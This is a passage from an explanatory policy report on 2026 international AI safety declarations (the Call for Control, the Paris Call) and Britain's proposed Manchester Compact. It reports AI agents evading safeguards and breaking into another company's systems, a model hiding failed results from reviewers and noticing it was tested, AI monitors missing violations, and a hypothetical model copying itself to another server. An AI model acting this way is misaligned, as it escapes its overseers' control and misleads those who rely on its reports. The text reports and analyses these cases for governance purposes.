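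It also does not show who gains and who pays. The developer may bear most of the 200 million, while the 100 billion could fall on hospitals and households in several countries. A business department is in close contact with the developer and can get its cost estimate. Nobody can document losses from a disaster that did not happen, so ministries may give too little weight to the benefits of preventing one.

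### Thresholds, reversible steps and resilience

Governments can choose measures that rely less on a single estimate. Régis and colleagues discuss a short guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The guide proposes that governments make society more resilient by reducing its weak points, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt as they learn more. The table compares resilience with two other approaches.

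| Approach | How it works | What officials still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A specified test result triggers a safeguard or a pause | How to measure the ability, and what level is too dangerous |
| Reversible step | The government takes a temporary or limited measure and reviews it | Which harms and costs it could not undo |
| Resilience | Hospitals, banks and utilities prepare to keep working through a failure and recover afterwards | Which services are weakest, and which failures could spread |

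A threshold is based on something a laboratory can try to measure now, rather than on a forecast. Officials may be unable to estimate the yearly chance of a biological attack, but they can test whether a model gives a novice substantial help in planning one. They still have to decide how much help crosses the threshold, and their view of the danger will affect that decision. Institutes also need to run the test in the same way, or the same model could cross the threshold in one country and not in another.

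Reversible steps are attractive when officials expect to learn a lot soon. A government might require outside tests under a rule that expires after two years unless parliament renews it. Several of the Carolina Principles support this approach, including supervised trials and the promise to update rules based on experience. The ministers presented these mainly as ways to remove barriers, but officials can also learn from a trial that a product needs stricter rules.

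A company cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, because thousands of people may have copies that neither the company nor a government can recall. Delaying the release by a month means people get to use the model a month later, but if testers discover a serious danger in that time, the company can still keep the weights private. This is a good reason to test open-weight models especially carefully before release, although officials would still have to decide how long to test.

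Delays can also have lasting effects. A start-up may run out of money during a long review, and a temporary agency may become permanent. Officials should therefore look for harms they could not undo, both from delaying and from going ahead.

Resilience also protects people from events unrelated to AI. In another invented example, a country spends 200 million a year on backup systems for its hospitals. Ordinary cyber-attacks already cost the hospitals 1 billion a year, and the backups reduce that by a fifth. The savings cover the cost of the programme without counting any protection against AI risks. Officials can check the 1 billion against past records, which they could not do for the disaster in the earlier example.

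But resilience moves much of the cost from the developer to the public. A hospital pays for backups against attacks that a safer model might have made harder, and a poor country may not be able to afford those backups. Resilience also helps only if people can recover. Backups would not undo the deaths from an engineered disease or restore control over a system that had escaped its operators.

The three approaches work best together. A government could pay for backups now, require tests for a limited period, and use the results to decide where to set a threshold. It could fund the backups without waiting for an international agreement, but a threshold for a model used in many countries would benefit from one.

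### Does safety lead to more adoption?

Ministers have much less need to weigh risk against growth if safety and growth support each other. At the White House in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that trust and innovation did not conflict and that "safety is how trust is earned". OECD governments had made a similar assumption in 2019, and G20 ministers did so when they wrote that trustworthy and timely adoption could maximise the benefits of new technology.

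The claim is that safer systems make people trust AI more, and that people who trust AI use it more. The available figures give little support to the strong version, that adoption depends on safety. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries more than doubled in two years when most safety measures were voluntary. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These figures cover different groups and years, so they do not show how worry affects use, but they suggest that AI can spread quickly among firms while the public remains uneasy.

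People may use a product they distrust because their employer requires it or their competitors have it. They may also trust an unsafe product, because few customers can inspect a model and advertising it confidently costs less than testing it well. Safety reliably increases trust only when buyers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

The claim is more plausible for organisations such as hospitals and banks, which have to answer to regulators and to patients or customers for their mistakes, and so have good reason to want proof that a system works before they buy it. Safety requirements could increase adoption there even if they made little difference to the use of chatbots at home. A serious accident could also cause firms to abandon a technology they had been using without much thought, so preventing one would protect adoption as well as people.

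Officials could test this by comparing hospitals that receive independent test results before choosing an AI system with similar hospitals that do not. If the first group adopted more AI and had no more accidents, the claim would hold for those hospitals. The new audits of American companies could provide similar evidence, but only if customers can see the results.

Even good evidence of this kind would not settle the hardest decisions. When a developer finds that a profitable model gives attackers dangerous help and cannot fix the problem, the safe choice is to keep the model off the market. Customers then lose a useful product, and the government has to decide whether preventing the expected harm is worth that loss.

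## The declarations of autumn 2026: the Call for Control and the Paris Call

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, less than three weeks after the G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill. In it, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and asked UN members to consider creating an international body for such models. On 9 November, France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. Neither declaration is legally binding.

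### Why the leaders acted

In the preceding months, AI agents had evaded safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. People who build AI were also giving public warnings, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic and warned on X in the second week of September about how fast the technology was advancing. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told a news agency that "we" would have intervened if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. By then he was in close contact with other leaders and prepared to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly.

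Governments license arms makers and control their exports, so they have legal ways to intervene. Few governments have similar powers over AI developers, and Norway cannot give orders to a laboratory in California. An appeal to other leaders was one of the few things Støre could do quickly.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call with Norway's prime minister. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the heads of the largest American AI companies had themselves warned about where their companies' work was heading. It adds that the UN Secretary-General counts uncontrolled AI as one of three threats to humanity's existence, along with the climate and inequality crises.

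In the same announcement, Støre said that AI could strengthen the economy and improve public services, but that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can control them. In the Call, the leaders note warnings that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks" but do not ask for a slowdown, which probably made it easier for some of them to sign.

### The three requests

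The leaders' requests take up only a few lines of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should co-ordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
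3. UN member states should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating an international institution". It should be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The leaders address the first request to companies, which can make tests compulsory under their own rules but can also change those rules. A lasting requirement would need a law, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. The European Commission is the signatory closest to being able to enforce such a requirement, because of its powers under the AI Act.

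Shared incident reports would let governments learn from accidents abroad. If an AI agent escaped from a test at one company, officials in another country could ask their own developers whether they used the same set-up. The request for expertise in every region matters most to signatories such as Kenya, whose testing institute has staff but no publicly documented computing power.

The proposed institution would depend on the other two requests. States would first have to agree which abilities count, for example how much help a model can give someone who wants to attack a power grid. A tester would need access to the model, and someone would have to report the result. The institution could then call a meeting, but the leaders did not say what the states should do there.

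"Verification" means checking whether a company or state has done what it promised. An institution that "enables" verification might send inspectors or only approve methods for others to use. The agreed text commits nobody to more than exploring the idea, but Stubb described the plan more firmly in the Finnish announcement, saying that the signatories encouraged UN members to act to establish such institutions.

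### Who signed the Call

The Finnish list has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other 19 signatories represented Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most were presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. In Norway, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) also reported the launch on 21 September.

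The Dutch government published the statement a day later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or Finland may have been counted twice, since 21 national leaders had signed.

France did not sign the Call at its launch, though it could have joined later because the leaders left it open for endorsement. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible, since Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland had all signed, but warned against reading it as opposition. That warning was sensible, because two days after the launch France presided over the Security Council's meeting on AI and argued there for common rules.

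China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States also did not sign. The companies with the most capable models are American and Chinese, so the signatories were mostly asking for controls on other countries' firms. This had few drawbacks for them at home, but they cannot impose such controls without help from the governments that did not sign.

### The meeting in Paris

President Macron had already argued for joint regulation of advanced AI at the G7 summit in Evian in June. According to SecurityWeek, Sam Altman of OpenAI said there that countries needed an international forum to draw up guardrails, and that safety should not be left to technology companies. A week before the summit, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Macron welcomed American officials' recognition that frontier models were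 dangerous, but criticised the order as nationalist. The order had also cut off other countries' citizens without their governments' agreement, which gave those governments a practical reason to want a say.

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video. They included heads of government, researchers and leaders of major AI laboratories, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Macron wanted independent, public assessments of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

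These priorities correspond to the three commitments in the Paris Call. The signatories say their work continues earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process, the companies' promises in Seoul and the Call for Control. They are particularly concerned about the misuse of AI for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about loss of control.

### What the signatories promised and what they only recognised

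In the Paris Call, "commit" and "agree" introduce promises, while "recognize" and "acknowledge" do not oblige a signatory to do anything. The table sorts the main provisions of the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) accordingly.

| Who | What they promise | What they only recognise |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository; strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; information sharing and early warning | The role the Network of government institutes can play; the value of classifying incidents in the same way, and of exploring a new mechanism for co-operation |
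| Governments | Secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |
| Developers | Disclosure of models' capabilities, limitations and known risks; support for independent evaluation where appropriate; mechanisms to shut down models; work on clear internal governance | The danger of people removing a model's safeguards; the importance of continuous risk management, monitoring, internal red-teaming and protection for researchers who report problems |

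The only promise that governments make separately from the other signatories is about whistleblowers. It could be valuable, because an employee may be the first to know that a company has ignored a bad test result. Governments promise that whistleblowers can speak "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A telephone line cannot protect someone from dismissal or a lawsuit, so a country without suitable employment law would have to change its laws to keep the promise.

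The developers' promises are more concrete. The Paris Call makes developers responsible for providing a way to shut a system down, a task the OECD's safety principle did not assign to anyone. The Call also covers training and internal use, when a company could lose control of a model before releasing it. The Council of Europe's treaty leaves out much of this pre-release activity.

Developers only have to be able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes copies that people have downloaded. This is a large gap for open-weight models, which several of the signatories publish or host. The signatories also did not agree on when a developer should use the shutdown mechanism, so one company could leave its mechanism unused during an incident that another would treat as an emergency.

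The promise on independent evaluation has more qualifications. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives outside testers a week with each model could change nothing and still say it had kept the promise. In September the leaders had asked for mandatory tests and "sufficient access". The Paris Call is weaker on this point, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, while no company signed the Call for Control.

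All signatories promise strict compliance with the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Where an authority has set or recognised none for frontier models, a company has nothing to comply with. The signatories did not say which country's standards apply when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in others.

The signatories firmly commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning on incidents, but their language on the details is weaker. They "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of agreeing how to classify them. They also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They would have to agree on classification early. Otherwise, if an agent reached an outside server during a test, one company might record a configuration error while another reported a loss of control,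 and a government that added up their reports would learn little.

They also hope to include "precursor signals", which are signs of danger that appear before anyone suffers serious harm. Aviation authorities have long collected near-miss reports for the same reason. A company has less incentive to admit to a near miss than to an accident that outsiders have already noticed, so collecting these signals would probably work only if the reports were confidential or compulsory.

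Developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", which is editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They promise no remedy, and in the same sentence they mention preserving the benefits of open-weight development. That balance probably made it easier for companies such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face to sign.

Work on a common framework could begin soonest, because the Network already has a guide to testing and its members have compared their methods. Publishing results in one format would let a ministry in Freetown or Manama read a report from a British or Canadian institute without working out how each had scored the model. But the most worrying results, such as detailed findings on biological weapons, are also the most sensitive, and signatories promise to publish only non-sensitive results. The repository's contents are also undecided, though it "could"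 include testing protocols and the results of stress tests.

### Two copies with different signatories

Governments published the declaration on their own websites, and the copies do not match. The table compares the Dutch copy with the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

| | Canadian version | Dutch version |
|---|---|---|
| Date of publication | 9 November | 10 November |
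| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Cohere, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, except Sakana AI |
| Civil society and research groups | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None |
| Where signatories want immediate results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same, plus verification |

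The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also includes verification, so the Canadian copy is the exception in omitting it. Canada's page seems to have gone online about an hour before the French one, so it may contain an earlier draft. Canada probably did not object to verification, since its prime minister had signed the Call for Control, in which leaders asked for an institution to enable it.

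The extra word, "verification", has little immediate effect. It appears among the areas of consensus from the day's discussion, but the commitments that follow contain no procedure for checking whether signatories keep their promises. A government could cite the word at a later meeting to argue for such a procedure, but not to demand an inspection now.

The differences between the lists are easier to explain, at least in part. Canada's version describes the statement as open to new endorsements and "being updated". Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone were on the Dutch list by the following day, although both versions give 9 November as the date everyone signed. Either the three signed late that day, or the date is that of the ceremony and the list includes everyone who had joined by publication. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or the Dutch foreign ministry left it out. The ministry listed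 no civil-society groups, so it may have used a different list.

Keeping a declaration open lets a government that needs more time to consult its ministries join a few days later, without the others having to renegotiate the text. But latecomers have to accept wording they may not have helped to write, and sources can give different numbers of supporters. On the evening of 10 November, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still reported the original six countries, hours after the Dutch government had reported nine.

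A treaty has a single official keeper, called the depositary, who records each signature and its date. The Paris Call appears not to have one, so anyone who cites the number of signatories should also give the date of the count and who published it. The same problem arose after the New Delhi summit, when the number of supporters kept rising for days.

Other ministers also continue the work of the declarations afterwards. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work more closely on AI, including on security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway's minister Torgeir Micaelsen has announced that frontier AI safety will be the country's main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital co-operation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as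 Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Nordic-Baltic group gives officials a meeting where they can follow up a leaders' text, and it is small enough for them to compare what each country has done.

Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit, held in Barbados on 23 November, had heeded the Call for Control. The Finnish communications ministry summed up the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed development with more evenly shared benefits. That overlaps with the Call's general aims but is much less specific than mandatory testing or a new institution. Finland also has an interest in showing that its own initiative had influence.

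### Taking part without signing

Macron said after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on his three priorities. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, as Stanciuc notes.

The American position is consistent with the government's earlier opposition to international controls on AI at the Security Council. Bessent's presence still let the administration hear what American companies were promising abroad. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have now accepted commitments that their own government has not, which could put them in a difficult position. In September the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, and the Paris Call would give neither company legal grounds to refuse a similar request.

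Google and Meta both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier and agreed there to outside audits, so they do not oppose every promise of this kind. They may have had reservations about particular wording, or preferred to make commitments to their home government. Their absence weakens the plan for early warning because Google, for example, has not promised under the Paris Call to tell the others if one of its models causes a serious incident.

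Most of the leaders who supported the Call for Control are also missing from the Dutch list. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway appear on both that list and the Call's launch list. Germany, Singapore and the European Commission, for example, are only on the launch list. The two declarations therefore have largely different supporters, even though the Paris signatories cite the Call as a foundation.

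### The missing risk limits

The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc, reporting the criticism, writes that companies promised shutdown switches and outside testing, but that there are no shared risk limits. In September 2025, CeSIA and other campaigners had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", risks that no developer may take.

In a hypothetical case, two developers each find that a model in training has tried to copy itself to another server. Both have the shutdown mechanism they promised. One shuts its model down and tells its government, while the other adds monitoring and continues training. Without a shared limit, both can say they followed the Paris Call, and an independent evaluator has no agreed basis for saying the second developer went too far.

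No court could enforce a shared limit in a voluntary text. But outsiders could compare a company's conduct with the limit, which is hard to do when the standard is "where appropriate".

The best reply to CeSIA is that governments need a common way to measure risk before they can set a common limit. Government institutes can still get different scores from the same model, a problem the first Paris commitment addresses. A text with strict limits would also probably have attracted fewer developers, and governments need developers' co-operation to test a model before release.

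This is a good argument for limits that depend on a precise score, but it works less well for others. Governments would not need a new benchmark to agree that no developer should keep running a model after losing the ability to shut it down, or that nobody should use AI to develop biological weapons. They have also heard the argument for patience before. Ministers in Seoul promised in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds, and more than two years later there are none. The Paris signatories set no date for completing their common framework, so nobody can yet say when the measurements would be good enough to support a limit.

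## The UK's proposed Manchester Compact: how one government justifies its aim

Britain signed the Paris Call in November 2026 and proposed its own agreement, the Manchester Compact, three weeks later. The G20's members would agree to keep humans in control of AI. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, hopes to conclude the compact in Manchester in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as G20 president. His government has not published a draft, but it has explained what it wants, why it is worried and why it would rather seek an international agreement than pass a law immediately.

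### Who decides AI policy in London

According to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026), Burnham merged the science department with the business department in July 2026. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade supports research and young companies. The Cabinet Office took over AI policy, the AI Security Institute and the job of spreading AI through the civil service. The culture department took over responsibility for online safety and disinformation.

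Several ministers can therefore still claim responsibility for AI. If a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice, the culture department could treat it as an online safety issue, while the institute studied the model and the business department worried about the company's investment plans. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

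On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet Committee on AI, which he will chair. Decisions by British cabinet committees bind all ministers, so the committee can settle disputes between departments before Britain negotiates internationally. It is supposed to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, and the balance will depend a good deal on Burnham.

### From the UN speech to the Liaison Committee

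Burnham was under pressure at home before he went to the United Nations. On 4 September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had just put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

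On 22 September, Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the G20 would work on AI safety standards under Britain's presidency (NDTV, *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*, 2026). He presented Britain as an honest broker for a global deal (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026) and argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

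The AI minister, Narayan, gave a more practical reason for working through the G20. He said on 12 October that developers now distribute increasingly capable models openly, so no country can isolate itself from them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He promised that the institute would publish its first ideas on technical standards that afternoon.

On 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were. The institute's directors wrote to him the next day, and on 30 November he launched the Manchester Compact at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. The government published the directors' letter about ten minutes after its press release on the hearing, so the MPs probably had little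 chance to study it before the questioning.

### The four guardrails

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact, all of which overlap with earlier agreements.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | Closest earlier text | What negotiators still have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | The OECD's provision on overriding systems; the Paris Call's shutdown mechanisms | When a developer must step in |
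| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | The Hiroshima code; the Paris Call | What counts as an incident, and how quickly to report it |
| Independent verification | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | The Paris Call; the White House accord | Who chooses the experts, and what they may see |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | The OECD's principle on growth and well-being | How anyone could tell whether a country had complied |

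Burnham's main argument is about "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, he told the Liaison Committee that this would be a "dangerous tipping point" because people might not understand the resulting systems or be able to control them. He also argued that elected governments should shape the future of a technology that could transform healthcare and create jobs.

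His third argument concerned a cyber-attack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline the week before. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The investigation was still under way. Even if it confirms that AI was involved, people would have misused a tool that did what they asked. That would be a good reason to improve cyber defences and keep AI away from criminals, but it would not be evidence that developers are losing control of their models.

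### The institute's letter as evidence

The case for the control guardrail rests mainly on the letter to Burnham from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They wrote that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always behaves as its developers want, and that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They argued that as AI takes over more of its own development, progress could speed up and people could become less able to monitor it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the data behind these claims.

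| Evidence | Who produced it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The work of OpenAI's research agents in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares | OpenAI | It measures how much the agents ran, not what they achieved |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | It depends on what the company counts as "led" |
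| GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs suspected that someone was examining it | The institute | It covers one model, which may behave differently outside a test |
| The same model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought | The institute | It covers one model as a reviewer, and other monitors may do better |

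The company figures could mislead in either direction. A developer that wants investors has a reason to exaggerate what its AI can do, while one that fears regulation has a reason to play it down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has made a more independent estimate using Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

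This is still some way from full recursive self-improvement, which *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines as an AI system proposing, making, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without people. At Anthropic, people still led about three-quarters of the research in August. The share led by AI rose extremely fast from February, but it could level off if the remaining work is harder to automate or if the company decides to keep people in charge of it.

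The result on transcripts is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to use AI to supervise AI. The model missed more violations when it could read the reasoning behind them, even though more information should help a reviewer. One possible explanation is that written reasoning can make bad conduct look justified. A company that relied on such a reviewer could miss half the violations it was looking for while believing it was watching its models closely.

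De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This does not show that the techniques will fail, but it still matters. Aviation regulators, for example, would not let an airline carry passengers in a new aircraft merely because nobody had shown that it would crash. The letter therefore supports making developers prove that their systems are safe more strongly than it supports predicting that people will lose control.

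The directors said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham read those words to the committee. In the press release, however, he said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The stronger wording may help him get other leaders' attention, but governments that come to think he overstated the evidence will be harder to persuade next time.

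### What the money is for

The government's Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, had already provided £200 million. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how it would divide the new money, so the total gives little indication of how many more models the institute will be able to test. Some of the money will protect public services against attacks of any origin.

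The government also plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham cited the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to show why such measures matter, but the bill would not automatically cover the department. Ministers have promised an amendment that commits them to review whether the bill should cover government services.

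Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with AI's wider problems, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A water company would have to report an attack that used an AI agent, but the bill's main purpose is not to make developers report an agent that escaped from a test.

### What Parliament has been able to find out

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, called for comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to each system's risks. It also wanted stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators.

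Ten days later Burnham warned MPs about AI systems that build their own successors. No existing regulator is responsible for such systems. The policy in the government's reply to the committee is reasonable for everyday uses of AI, but it does not address the danger Burnham described.

MPs have also found it hard to obtain evidence. A committee examining AI, business and the future of the workforce asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute. According to a letter published by UK Parliament, nobody confirmed the request for almost two months, and the institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

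Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, had a similar problem with Anthropic. METR had published its report on the company's research with some passages removed, and Byrne asked for the full version. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for keeping material from the public did not justify keeping it from a committee.

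Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a leaked method could speed up the development that worries both sides. But the dispute shows that negotiators would have to decide, under the compact's guardrail on verification, how much control a developer can have over its own evaluation. Anthropic chose METR, gave it access and removed passages from the result. If the G20 agrees only that "independent experts" can check developers, this arrangement might already comply, and a parliament might still not see the findings it most wants.

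### Can the compact build on the September text?

Britain's negotiators will start from the wording that G20 technology ministers agreed in September. The ministers did not mention frontier models or loss of control, but in the Carolina Principles they accepted new rules for novel matters that existing law cannot adequately address. A model that designs its successor is a good candidate for such rules. The ministers also encouraged members to advance the science of measuring AI, and the institute's proposed standards could help with that. Britain can therefore present the compact as carrying out the September text, which should be easier for the United States to accept than a reversal.

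Verification will be harder to include, because the ministers promised to preserve national sovereignty and the White House had wanted no new bodies to oversee AI. Britain could avoid creating a new body by asking existing government institutes to do the checking. However, only eight of the G20's 21 members belong to the institutes' Network in their own right, and Brazil, China and India are not among them.

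Burnham has offered to share the British institute's expertise with other countries, which could narrow this gap. For instance, Brazilian officials might ask the institute to test a model before they used it in hospitals. But they would be relying on a British judgement, and some G20 governments may prefer to wait until they can make their own.

### Does it need both the United States and China?

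In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both the United States and China to join. At the G20, it needs them partly because members agree texts by consensus. Nine of the 21 members have supported the Call for Control or the Paris Call, if the European Commission's signature counts for the EU. Burnham has to persuade the other twelve at least not to object.

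Whether an agreement would work without the United States or China depends on what it covers. A limit on the speed of AI development needs both, because neither country's companies would want to slow down while the other's carried on. Amodei has proposed such a limit on recursive self-improvement. Incident reporting can start with fewer countries, because their developers can learn from one another's accidents whether or not China has signed. The United States matters most for tests before release, because its companies have the most capable models and keep most of them closed.

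Neither the United States nor China will be easy to bring in. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by POLITICO, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from large technology companies, disagreements within the British government and a very tight timetable. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries were already moving further apart on AI before Burnham made his proposal.

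China and the United States could probably both accept his central principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Russia said much the same at the Security Council in September. But compliance would be difficult to check, because China would be unlikely to admit American inspectors and the United States opposes international controls.

Britain's claim to be an honest broker is also open to question. It belongs to a testing network that does not include China, and it told the Security Council that the full benefits of AI depend on regulation. Its institute needs the goodwill of American companies, and the White House interrupted the institute's access to new models for 17 days in the autumn. Chinese negotiators may doubt Britain's neutrality, and the Americans know that Britain has a lot to lose from a dispute.

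If the G20 cannot agree, Britain could turn to a "coalition of the willing", the phrase in Enikos's headline. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers, influential countries less powerful than the United States or China, increasingly see a need to co-operate. Together they could refuse to buy AI systems that lacked independent testing. That would give developers a commercial reason to accept tests of the products they sell, but much less reason to let outsiders monitor a model during training.

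### The comparison with 2009

Britain has brokered a large G20 agreement before. In April 2009, during the global financial crisis, G20 leaders met in London and announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, much of it through the International Monetary Fund. They also turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which reviews what its members have done but cannot make binding rules.

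Bank failures spread across borders, as a dangerous AI model could, and in both industries a few large companies know more about the risks than the officials who supervise them. A body like the Financial Stability Board, in which governments review one another, might be about the most the G20 would accept for AI.

The leaders who met in London, however, did so nearly seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, and they could all see the damage in their own economies. Burnham is asking governments to act on a forecast that his own advisers call highly uncertain. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The accidents and cyber-attacks of 2026 have alarmed governments, but they have caused far smaller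 losses than the financial crisis did.

In 2009, governments could also act by lending to the International Monetary Fund and rescuing their own banks, and every member wanted the recession to end. In AI, private companies hold the models, and the countries where those companies are based may lose an advantage if they slow down.

Even in 2009, regulation took longer to agree than funding. Banking supervisors did not publish the main international rules requiring banks to hold more capital until December 2010, and they then gave banks years to comply. Those rules are a closer parallel to the compact than the $1.1 trillion is. The experience of 2009 suggests that the G20 can act quickly after a disaster, but it is little help to a government that wants to prevent one.

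### Agreement abroad before a law at home

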